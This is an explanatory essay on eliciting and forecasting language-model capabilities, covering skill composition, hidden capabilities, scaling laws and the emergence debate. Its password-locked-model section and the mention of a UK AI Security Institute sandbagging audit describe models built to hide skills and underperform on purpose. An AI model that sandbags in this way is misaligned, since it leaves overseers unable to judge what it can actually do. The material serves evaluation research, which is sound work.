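The coverage factor measures how rare the situations in a long task were during single-step practice. If practice covers them as well as possible, the factor equals the number of steps, so with a 1% error rate per step, the failure rate over 20 steps is at most 20%. If some situations were ten times rarer in practice, the factor could reach 200, and the bound would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. A model that is 99% accurate on separate skills may therefore fail most combinations.

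In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining existing problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. In the joined problem, X is this sum, Y is 6 less than X, and Y replaces a 1 in a second problem. The model has to solve the first problem before it can solve the second.

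Four models of 4 to 30 billion weights scored higher after training on joined problems than after training on an equally large set of the originals. The gains ranged from 2.2 to 11.5 points on average across six benchmarks. The models trained on pairs also got better at chains of three problems, with the 4-billion-weight model's accuracy rising from 40% to 69%.

Joined problems are harder than the originals, but two control experiments suggest that difficulty alone, without a new ability to combine skills, doesn't explain the gain. Training on two unlinked problems placed side by side gave worse results than ordinary training. Linking the problems but supplying the intermediate value removed the benefit, so the model apparently had to find that value itself and then use it.

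However, longer chains are not always new combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems. Yuan and colleagues' 64% on new pairs is therefore better evidence of composition than their results on longer chains, because the longer chains also required the model to repeat a familiar process more times.

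In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the strongest evidence that rewards can create something new. They trained a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. Reward training first made the single replacements more reliable, then merged several of them into one valid step, which the model reused. The same happened when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model found compressed solutions that the original rarely found in 1,024 attempts. This merging depended on earlier training that had organized the simple replacements into procedures that rewards could compress.

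### Whether a prompt alone is enough

Yue and colleagues' results support the idea that a prompt can be enough to draw out a skill. If a base model already writes the right solution once in 200 attempts, it doesn't need to learn a new skill, and the right prompt might make that solution common. "Alright" did this on a small scale. Until someone finds such a prompt, the ability is useful only on tasks where a person or program can recognize the one correct answer among hundreds.

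The composition experiments suggest that a model must be trained to combine skills before a prompt can make it do so. If practice on pairs gave Llama an ability it lacked before, no prompt could have brought that ability out of the earlier weights. Knowing how many skills a model has would then be little help in predicting how many combinations it can perform, and an auditor would need to know which combinations it had practised.

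Prompts still matter for the models people use now. Developers have already trained those models by reward on long mathematics and programming problems that require combining many skills. Whether that training created the ability to combine skills or only strengthened it, the ability is now in the models' weights, and a prompt can elicit it.

The experiments don't show whether a different prompt could have made the model combine its skills before it was trained with rewards, because sampling 1,024 answers to one prompt doesn't test other prompts. Yue and colleagues deliberately left worked examples out of their prompts. In Yuan and colleagues' study, more than half of the starting model's failures on chains of three functions occurred because it ignored the composition, for example by applying only one of the functions. Telling the model to work out the innermost function, write down the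 result and then apply the next one might prevent that mistake. If this instruction raised the starting model to the level of the trained one, training would have revealed an existing ability to combine functions, and the trained model's 25-point lead would reflect only how rarely the starting model used that ability without being told to.

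## Recovering skills that are known to be hidden

When an elicitation method fails to get a model to do a task, the method may be too weak, or the model may lack the skill. To find out how good a method is, researchers need to test it on models they already know have the skill.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) call a capability hidden from a tester if some prompt would bring it out without supplying it, but the tester doesn't know such a prompt. They say few such cases are known among ordinary models.

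To get test cases, some researchers look for models that fail with ordinary prompts but succeed when an experimenter changes something inside the network. Others hide a skill in a model on purpose.

### A hidden combination in an image generator

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) followed small diffusion models through training. These models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Each prompt was a set of numbers for the colour and size of a circle.

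Park and colleagues describe what an image-generating model can draw with a concept space, a graph with one axis for each property. With colour on one axis and size on the other, the four corners are large red, large blue, small red and small blue circles. The models trained on 2,048 pictures of each of the first three and none of small blue circles. A separate network classified the colour and size of every generated picture, so the researchers could plot the output as a point and track its movement during training.

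Early in training, a model asked for a small blue circle drew something close to a class it had seen. If the training pictures differed more in size than in colour, it got the size right first and drew small red circles. Later, its path through the concept space turned sharply towards the corner for small blue circles. Park and colleagues suspected that the model had become able to vary colour and size separately at this point, even though its pictures were still wrong.

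To check, they took saved copies of the model from different points in training and asked each for small blue circles in three ways:

- **Ordinary prompts** used the same kind of numbers as in training, such as 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue.
- **Overprompting** exaggerated the colour, up to 0.05 red, 0.05 green and 0.95 blue.
- **Latent intervention** left the prompt alone and changed the vector that the network computes from it, by strengthening the part that stands for "blue" and weakening the part that stands for "large".

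With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. With either of the other methods, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

Park and colleagues tried several strengths of each of the two alternative methods, which gave those methods an advantage. For overprompting, they reported the best of five. But both methods had the same advantage before step 6,000, when neither worked, so a lucky choice of setting doesn't explain the change.

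In another experiment, Park and colleagues used the small part of the network that turns the prompt's numbers into a vector. They took this part from the end of training and put it into earlier copies of the model. In some runs, the earlier copies could then draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts, starting with copies from about the point in training when the other methods began to work. This suggests that the rest of the network in those runs could already draw the combination, and further training only had to connect the prompt to it. In other runs, the transplant didn't help.

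The effect also appeared with photographs of celebrities. Park and colleagues trained a model on faces labelled by gender and by whether the person wore a hat, leaving out women in hats. After two million training steps, ordinary prompts for a woman in a hat still tended to produce women without hats. Latent intervention could make the model draw the hats. The accuracy of this method began to rise at around 500,000 steps.

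Here the weights supported a new combination that ordinary prompts missed. Overprompting only changes the prompt, so no one needed access to the network's internals to bring the combination out. However, there was only one combination to find, and the experimenters knew which property to exaggerate. The model may also have been moving the colour only part of the way towards blue, so that an ordinary request missed the target and an exaggerated one hit it. Such a model has the capability under the exaggerated prompt, but its control of colour is still poor.

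### Skills and answers that language models don't show

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran a similar test on Pythia, a family of open language models with public copies from many stages of training. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, added distracting text and asked for one name's task. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal vectors, to identify that task. When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers pushed the model's internal state towards the probe's answer. In the version with 1.4 billion weights, this corrected 2% of the model's errors early in training and 67% at the end.

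The rise resembles the turn in the image generators but is harder to interpret. By step 8,000, pushing towards the correct answer already fixed 80% of errors, while pushing towards the probe's answer fixed only 19%. Much of the later improvement may therefore come from more accurate probes. A corrected answer is also weak evidence that the model had the answer itself if an experimenter can make the model output a chosen word by pushing hard enough.

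A model can also fail to use a skill when asked for a direct answer, even though a familiar prompt would bring it out. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal vector as a long list of features, most of them inactive. They looked for features that were more active when a prompt asked for step-by-step work. They then boosted one of these features as the model began replying to a prompt that asked for a direct answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to work step by step.

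The boosted model also wrote longer answers, averaging about 83 tokens instead of 17, so the feature probably works much like the prompt "Let's think step by step". On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, accuracy stayed at about 28%, barely above guessing. Boosting the feature changed how the model approached questions, but it didn't supply whatever the model needed to answer these.

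Some omissions are closer to habits than to hidden skills. In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for stories and practical advice, and none of the 300 answers solved a problem by miracle or unexplained coincidence. When asked for examples of such solutions, the models gave them 80–87% of the time. One person labelled all the answers. The models had not been asked for such solutions in the first 300 answers, so the study shows a preference about content more than a failure to use a skill.

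Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, studied information that a probe can read from a model but the model often fails to state. The task was to classify requests by three properties: whether answering needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world, as booking a hotel does but finding one doesn't. Across four models of seven to nine billion weights, probes got all three properties right for 92.5–94.8% of requests. The models, given definitions and four examples, answered all three correctly for 54–69%.

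Most of that gap may have little to do with hidden knowledge. The probes learned the categories from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had to apply an unfamiliar scheme from a description. Classifiers trained on only the text of the same 1,600 requests also beat the models easily, scoring 83–86%. The probes' lead over the best of these classifiers was only 7 to 9 percentage points, though it grew to at least 19 on requests with misleading wording. One such request gave the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and then asked for that number. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that another prompt might get the models to state the categories correctly.

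Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced a similar failure to its cause. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Yet a probe gave a randomly chosen valid conclusion a higher reading than a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time.

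The answer could often be recovered from the scores the model uses to pick its next token, too. The lead of "yes" over "no" was larger for the valid conclusion in 89% of such pairs, but "yes" always led, so the model always wrote it. Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, but mainly by shifting the scores toward "no", which has the same effect, so they did little to improve the model's logic.

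Villuri and colleagues also tried a task where the model appeared to have no hidden answer to find. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. On long paths, the probe ranked a random pair correctly only 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. This shows that the method doesn't find hidden answers in every task, though the model may still have known where the ant was, since a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.

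A badly placed threshold might also explain a more worrying result. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a model whose internal states separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with a score of 98.2%, while its written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls the difference a 53-point gap, but the first figure measures how well the internal states rank cases and the second measures how often the model flags a hazard. A model that ranks cases almost perfectly but flags too few of them would produce both figures. However, the paper also reports that methods that act on the model's internals could not correct the errors, so the threshold may not be the whole problem.

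### Password-locked models

In all these cases, researchers had to infer that the skill was there. Greenblatt and colleagues removed this uncertainty by deliberately hiding skills in models. A password-locked model does a task well when its prompt includes a password, and otherwise answers like a much weaker model. Testers can measure how well the model does with the password, and then how much of that performance another method recovers without it. The password was usually the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which gives no hints about how to do the task.

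They locked models of about seven billion weights on four realistic tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then fine-tuned these models on correct answers to prompts that lacked the password.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but MMLU took a few hundred. One likely reason is that an MMLU answer is one of four letters, which carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution shows the model how to work out an answer. On the code explanations, fine-tuning never matched the performance that the password produced, probably because the hidden skill came from reinforcement learning and was better than the examples.

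The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama but often stayed far below their hidden skill level, however many answers they trained on.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could weaken the lock whatever the examples contained. They trained the locked models on poor answers from the weaker model, which should have taught them nothing useful. Accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was too small to explain the main result, but it shows that part of a recovery can be unrelated to the content of the examples.

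Training on examples from one subject often restored skills in others. Training on one area of mathematics restored the rest, and training on mathematics helped restore programming in a model locked on both. This worked even when each subject had its own password. On MMLU, the benefit varied more between subjects. This spread helps a tester who has good examples for only some of the tasks that matter, but it may have happened partly because the locks were similar.

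The researchers used reinforcement learning for cases where a tester has no good examples but can recognize a correct answer. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation, provided the locked model sometimes succeeded without the password. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at the subject. The method failed when the locked model produced random tokens, because there was nothing to reward.

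### Prompting compared with light training

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists prompting and fine-tuning on a particular capability as the two common ways to elicit what a model can do. Prompting is convenient because developers can use the same model to test many capabilities. Fine-tuning needs access to the weights, separate training for each capability, and either good examples or a way to grade answers.

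Prompting can be enough when the obstacle is simple. Four examples in the prompt helped Qwen3-0.6B as much as correcting its threshold directly, and asking Llama 3.1 8B for written steps helped slightly more than boosting a feature inside it. When the obstacle is stronger, light training has worked more reliably. Greenblatt and colleagues report that worked examples in a prompt sometimes failed to restore MMLU performance, while fine-tuning usually restored it. But they had designed the MMLU lock to hold when the prompt contained a correct example, so the comparison favoured training. They also warn that their models are a poor test of prompting in general, because they didn't specifically try to make the locks resist clever prompts.

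*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which prompting was an unreliable way to recover hidden performance. Training on a single correct example restored it, but sometimes also improved ordinary models. A higher score after light training therefore does not prove that anyone hid a skill. The ordinary models may already have had skills that earlier testing failed to bring out, or the training may have taught them something.

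The amount of training gives some indication of whether it brought out an existing skill or taught a new one. One solved problem cannot teach a model competition mathematics, so if one example restores performance across thousands of problems, the model must already have had most of what it needed. *Bits That Count* estimates how many bits of generally useful information a model absorbs during training, using a measure whose theory *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

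*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits the number of parameters that training can change. Adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Adjusting 100 parameters leaves little room to store a new skill, so at least the first half of such a gain looks like elicitation. The rest is harder to classify because there is no agreed number of parameters at which elicitation becomes teaching.

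### Why a locked skill is an easy case

A password-locked model could do the whole task before it was locked. Its developers had usually trained it specifically for that task, so the skill may be unusually easy to recover. The lock may also simply check for the password, whereas a natural failure to use a skill can depend on the context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues list both problems and expect that skills hidden by accident may need many more examples to recover.

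They tested one version of this concern with small transformers and a task adapted from Ramesh and colleagues. The models applied chains of functions to four numbers, choosing from 32 functions. Without the password, 16 of the functions left the numbers unchanged. Some models learned all the functions before the lock was added, while others trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still a small amount. Locks added to a finished model are therefore easier to undo than locks present from the start of training.

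Even here, the lock hid individual functions but not the ability to chain them. The locked model could still perform the chains that use only the 16 unaffected functions, which are about a quarter of all two-function chains. A test of the capability explosion would need a model that can perform every function but whose ability to chain them is locked. Locking an existing skill can't produce a combination that the model has never performed, because the model must be able to perform the combination before anyone can lock it.

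Park and colleagues' image generator comes closer, since its training contained no small blue circles. Among language models, Yuan and colleagues' Llama would be a good one to study, because it had learned 25 text functions separately but chained them badly. A researcher could fine-tune it on a handful of chained examples and test it on pairs of functions not in those examples. If a few examples were enough, the model probably already had the ability to chain functions, but if it took thousands, the training probably created that ability.

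## Predicting what a model will be able to do

Recovering a hidden skill requires a finished model, but developers and governments would also like to know what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it. The property they can forecast best is its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of about 2 nats.

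The loss falls along a smooth curve as training grows. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common formula for it:

loss = *a*/*N*ᵅ + *b*/*D*ᵝ + *e*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *e* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. Researchers find the other constants by training small models, then use the formula to predict the loss of larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. Each curve describes one way of training, so better data or a better design produces a new curve.

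A forecast of the loss gives little information about any one task. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 99%. The new model almost always succeeds where the old one almost always failed, but its average loss is lower by less than 0.00005 nats.

Forecasting a model's score on a task is much easier once existing models do better than guessing, because until then researchers have no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, note that OpenAI forecast scores on such tasks from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

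### Why combined abilities arrive late

Models are especially likely to show no progress for a long time on tasks that combine several skills. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues observed this in small image generators like those of Park and colleagues (*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, 2023). The pictures varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), which gave eight kinds. The models trained on four kinds, and the researchers checked during training whether they could draw the other four. The hardest was the small blue triangle, which differed in at least two properties from everything in the training set.

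The models learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data. Colour took longer, because most of the training pictures were red. The models used blue correctly around the twentieth pass for the easier kinds of picture missing from the training data, and around the fortieth for small blue triangles, whose score then rose suddenly. That score multiplied the probabilities for shape, size and colour, so it stayed low until the colour probability rose. A score that added the three probabilities rose smoothly.

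Okawa and colleagues illustrate the delay with a simple formula. If a model has a probability *p* of learning each of *n* skills at every training step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all of them after *t* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ. With *p* = 1%, the formula gives:

| Training steps | 1 skill | 5 skills | 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% | 6% |
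| 300 | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 400 | 98% | 91% | 70% |
| 500 | 99% | 97% | 88% |

A test of only the twenty-skill task would show almost no success for the first 200 steps and then a rapid rise. But the delay grows slowly with the number of skills. The chance of success reaches 90% after about 230 steps for one skill, 390 for five and 520 for twenty. Okawa and colleagues therefore expect continued training to produce "an explosion of capabilities", the phrase Ramesh and colleagues use about prompts.

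The formula assumes that a model can combine skills as soon as it has them all. Composition can explain why a combined ability appears late, but some combined abilities never appear, even when the model has every skill they require. Ramesh and colleagues' single-function models couldn't combine theirs, and neither could some of the image generators. In one experiment, a certain value in the prompt's code appeared in training only with small blue triangles. The model then drew small triangles for other requests containing that value, even when it should have drawn small circles, and fine-tuning did not fix this.

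### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose. GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion weights, but four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion. Some prompting methods also needed a large model. For example, step-by-step prompting helped Google's LaMDA with math word problems only at 68 billion weights. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted larger models' emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller ones.

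Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number, and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, the product rule gives these results:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
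|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

As a model improves at arithmetic, the number of wrong digits in its answers falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition by how far each answer was from the correct one, and found smooth improvement where counting only correct answers had shown jumps.

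Small tests also exaggerate jumps. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions. With more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance at both kinds of arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

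Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they became more likely to produce the right answer even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only has to choose an option. That objection is weak by itself, since multiple-choice answers are also marked either right or wrong.

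Better evidence comes from tests that measure the probability a model gives to the right answer instead of marking its answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did this for MMLU and for C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese. The probability of the right option still began to rise only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU and on a test of common sense. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps.

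*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who hold that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If so, some of these abilities were combinations of skills the model already had.

The two sides are compatible when a task requires every step to be correct. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure whether a model can make transfers. The model's accuracy on single digits may improve gradually while its usefulness jumps. The Okawa and Schaeffer papers describe nearly the same mathematics but draw opposite conclusions from it. Okawa and colleagues call the smooth, additive score deceptive because it suggests progress on a picture the model still can't draw.

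A jump of this kind is sudden but predictable. Anyone who had measured the model's accuracy on single digits could have calculated roughly when it would start to get whole answers right. The calculation requires a complete list of the steps, a way to test each one, and a model that combines them reliably.

### Forecasting from other benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues forecast performance on a task from scores on other tasks, without training any models. They worked as follows:

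1. They collected the scores of 77 base models on eight standard benchmarks.
2. They reduced each model's scores to three numbers, chosen to preserve as much as possible of the differences between models. The three numbers account for about 97% of those differences, and the first, a measure of general ability, accounts for nearly 80%.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score on a new task from the three numbers, usually using only the 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B.
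4. They used the curve to predict the scores of the 30 models trained with more.

The forecasts were close on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. With 77 models instead of the usual handful, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves. A similar method predicted GPT-4's score on AgentBench, a set of tasks for agents, from weaker models. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion weights. Most of the forecasts were reasonably accurate, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old results.

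The forecast curve for turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling did not match the stronger models' results, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks measured the necessary skill. Forecasts for agents were too low when they were based only on still weaker models. The method also needs a few models that score above chance on the task, and its forecasts are very uncertain when there are very few such models.

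The method relies on different abilities improving together, as they usually do. It is most likely to fail when a combination of skills depends on something the benchmarks do not measure, such as the ability to combine skills.

### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when models will succeed at tasks on which current models only guess. They found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models start to succeed at it, and that with more examples, even weaker models do. Suppose models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples start to succeed at a loss of 2.2 nats, and models fine-tuned on 500 start at 2.0. Extending the trend down to the handful of examples in a prompt might give 1.8, which is the forecast loss at which an ordinary prompt will start to work.

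For a given amount of fine-tuning data, they describe performance with a line that is flat and then rises:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

*B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which improvement begins, and *A* is how fast the score then rises. *E* is modeled as *k* (log *D*)ᵅ + *C*, where *D* is now the number of fine-tuning examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted to the results.

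The researchers fitted the formulas to saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the point where the ability actually appeared. They then left out the later copies to test how early the method could make a forecast. It needed about a quarter of the computing power required for the ability to appear on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on the other two benchmarks.

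An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in model size. LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. In another forecast, Snell and colleagues predicted that success would begin at a loss about 0.15 nats lower than that of the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. They estimate that this would take a model with about 325 billion weights, within a range of 250 to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model is that large, so nobody can check the forecast.

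They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, because fine-tuning on a limited set of examples may not improve all of those skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out skills the model already has or helps it learn new ones faster.

### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues proposed that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which models learn skills in a predictable order and learn combinations after their parts. They tested saved copies of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 53 simple tasks and 38 combined ones. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", and a combined one to turn "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as learned at the first copy that got at least a fixed share of the answers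 right, which was 80% in the main comparison.

The models learned skills in a similar order, with copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. But the average fell to about 0.5 when the researchers counted a skill as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score.

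In 54 of 76 cases, the ability to do the combined task appeared no earlier than the ability to do either part. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. All three involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task used phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the combined versions used single words, so the simple version may have been harder.

The scoring alone also makes some of this order likely. If a model is 80% accurate on each of two independent steps, it will get both right about 64% of the time, so it will reach 80% on the combination later than on the separate steps, even if combining them takes no extra learning.

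Liu and colleagues then predicted the whole learning curve of a combined task without testing the model on it during training. They used Todd and colleagues' function vectors and assumed that tasks with similar vectors have similar learning curves. The fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, and the average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points. When they based the predictions only on simple tasks, the error grew by 13.5 points on average. The learning curves of combined tasks therefore have something in common that is not found in the curves of simple tasks, as one would expect if combining skills is itself a skill that takes time to learn.

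These predictions are not yet forecasts of new abilities, because the method builds a task's vector from prompts that the model answers correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task at least some of the time. The researchers also left out tasks whose scores hardly changed during training. Most of these involved spelling the result backwards, which the models usually never learned to do. The reported accuracy therefore excludes the combinations that never appeared, which would have been the most useful to forecast.

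### Improvements found after release

Even a perfect forecast of a model's scores would apply only to the prompts and tools the forecaster had in mind. Davidson and colleagues addressed this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) by converting the improvement from each later technique into a compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more calculations developers would have to use in training to get the same improvement without the technique. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

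Ruan and colleagues' formulas for GSM8K can serve as an example. For Llama 2 models that answer directly, the formula is

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = 1.09 × log₁₀(compute) − 4.77

Compute is in units of 10²¹ operations. With step-by-step prompting, the two constants become 2.04 and 5.53. Llama 2 70B used 840 units, which gives an accuracy of 17% for direct answers and 61% with written steps. For direct answers to reach 61%, the first formula requires about 60,000 units, or 71 times as much training. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

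| Model | Direct answers | Written steps | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 17% | About 10 times |
| Llama 2 13B | 8% | 26% | About 16 times |
| Llama 2 70B | 17% | 61% | About 70 times |

The largest figure is uncertain because it comes from extending the curve for direct answers far beyond the models used to fit it, and that curve was slightly off for newer models. Still, the example shows that a prompting technique has no single compute-equivalent gain. Below about six units of compute, the formulas imply that written steps lower accuracy, which fits Wei and colleagues' observation that the technique helps only larger models. If direct answers levelled off below 61%, no amount of training would raise them to the accuracy reached with the prompt, and the gain would have no finite value.

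Such estimates are difficult to make for today's leading models because they require scores from a series of similar models with known training compute, and developers of proprietary models often don't publish that figure. A forecaster can estimate how much a known technique will help future models, as Ruan and colleagues did for step-by-step prompting, but can't do the same for a technique that nobody has invented yet.

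### Which forecasts composition undermines

Forecasts of average scores across many tasks are the most reliable, because a sudden gain on one task barely changes the average. Ruan and colleagues could forecast the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, reasonably well from training compute alone, although compute poorly predicted performance on the individual tasks they had studied. Forecasts are also useful for tasks that closely resemble those already measured, especially if weaker models have begun to succeed.

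Composition makes forecasting a model's score on a single task with many parts much riskier, because one missing part can keep the score near zero. It also weakens claims that a type of model has reached a fixed limit. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion weights and no major change of design. A limit measured with only one prompt or harness is even less certain, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

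The most useful warning that a model will soon be able to combine particular skills may come from tracking the skill it learns most slowly. In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, someone who tracked colour separately would have seen that it was holding back performance on small blue triangles, and could have expected a jump once colour improved. But this works only for combinations that someone has thought to break into parts.

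## What a capability test can and cannot show

A success in a capability test proves more than a failure does. If a model reliably solves a kind of problem with a given prompt, harness and number of attempts, it has that capability under those conditions. A failure shows only that the testers' own prompts and tools did not bring the capability out. To show that the model can't solve the problem at all, they would have to rule out every set-up that anyone might try.

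Successes can mislead too, because the model may have memorized an answer or guessed it. But a developer who wants a low score could use this as an excuse to discard successful runs. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises testers to exclude a high score only if they have specific evidence of memorization, such as long passages copied from a known solution. If the score drops significantly after testers discard or repeat runs, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming.

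### What 300 failures prove

If a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the chance that it fails 300 attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so testers who see 300 failures can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* failures in a row, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

A success rate below 1% can still matter. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of failing all 300 trials of a test. If the public then made a million attempts, about 1,000 would succeed.

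The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers might give the model ten attempts at each of 30 problems. If the model either always or never solves a given problem, the repeated attempts add no information. The 300 failures then count as 30, and the success rate could be as high as 9.5%.

More importantly, the result applies only to the kind of prompts the testers used. If one in 10,000 of the prompts they might write contains a phrase that makes the model succeed every time, their 300 trials have a 97% chance of missing it, and even 3,000 trials have a 74% chance. Anyone who knows the phrase can then make the model succeed reliably, even though its average success rate over the testers' prompts is tiny.

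In a companion protocol, METR (2024) explains how to use such statistics in a decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions once a model's score passes some threshold. If the 95% confidence interval for the score includes the threshold, the developer must either run all the tasks again or treat the model as over the threshold. A developer who keeps repeating the test until the result looks safe will eventually get a lucky result, so the protocol requires a statistical correction for stopping early.

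### How many combinations there are to test

There are 161,700 ways to choose three skills from 100. With 20 test questions for each combination, a full test has 3,234,000 questions. If the order of the skills matters, it has six times as many. Testing each of the 3.2 million questions with five prompts in three harnesses takes 48.5 million attempts.

A computer can grade millions of short answers, but a person who spent five minutes on each of the 3.2 million would need about 150 working years. Long tasks are also expensive to run. ARC Prize paid between $17,000 and $48,000 per run for several runs of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark.

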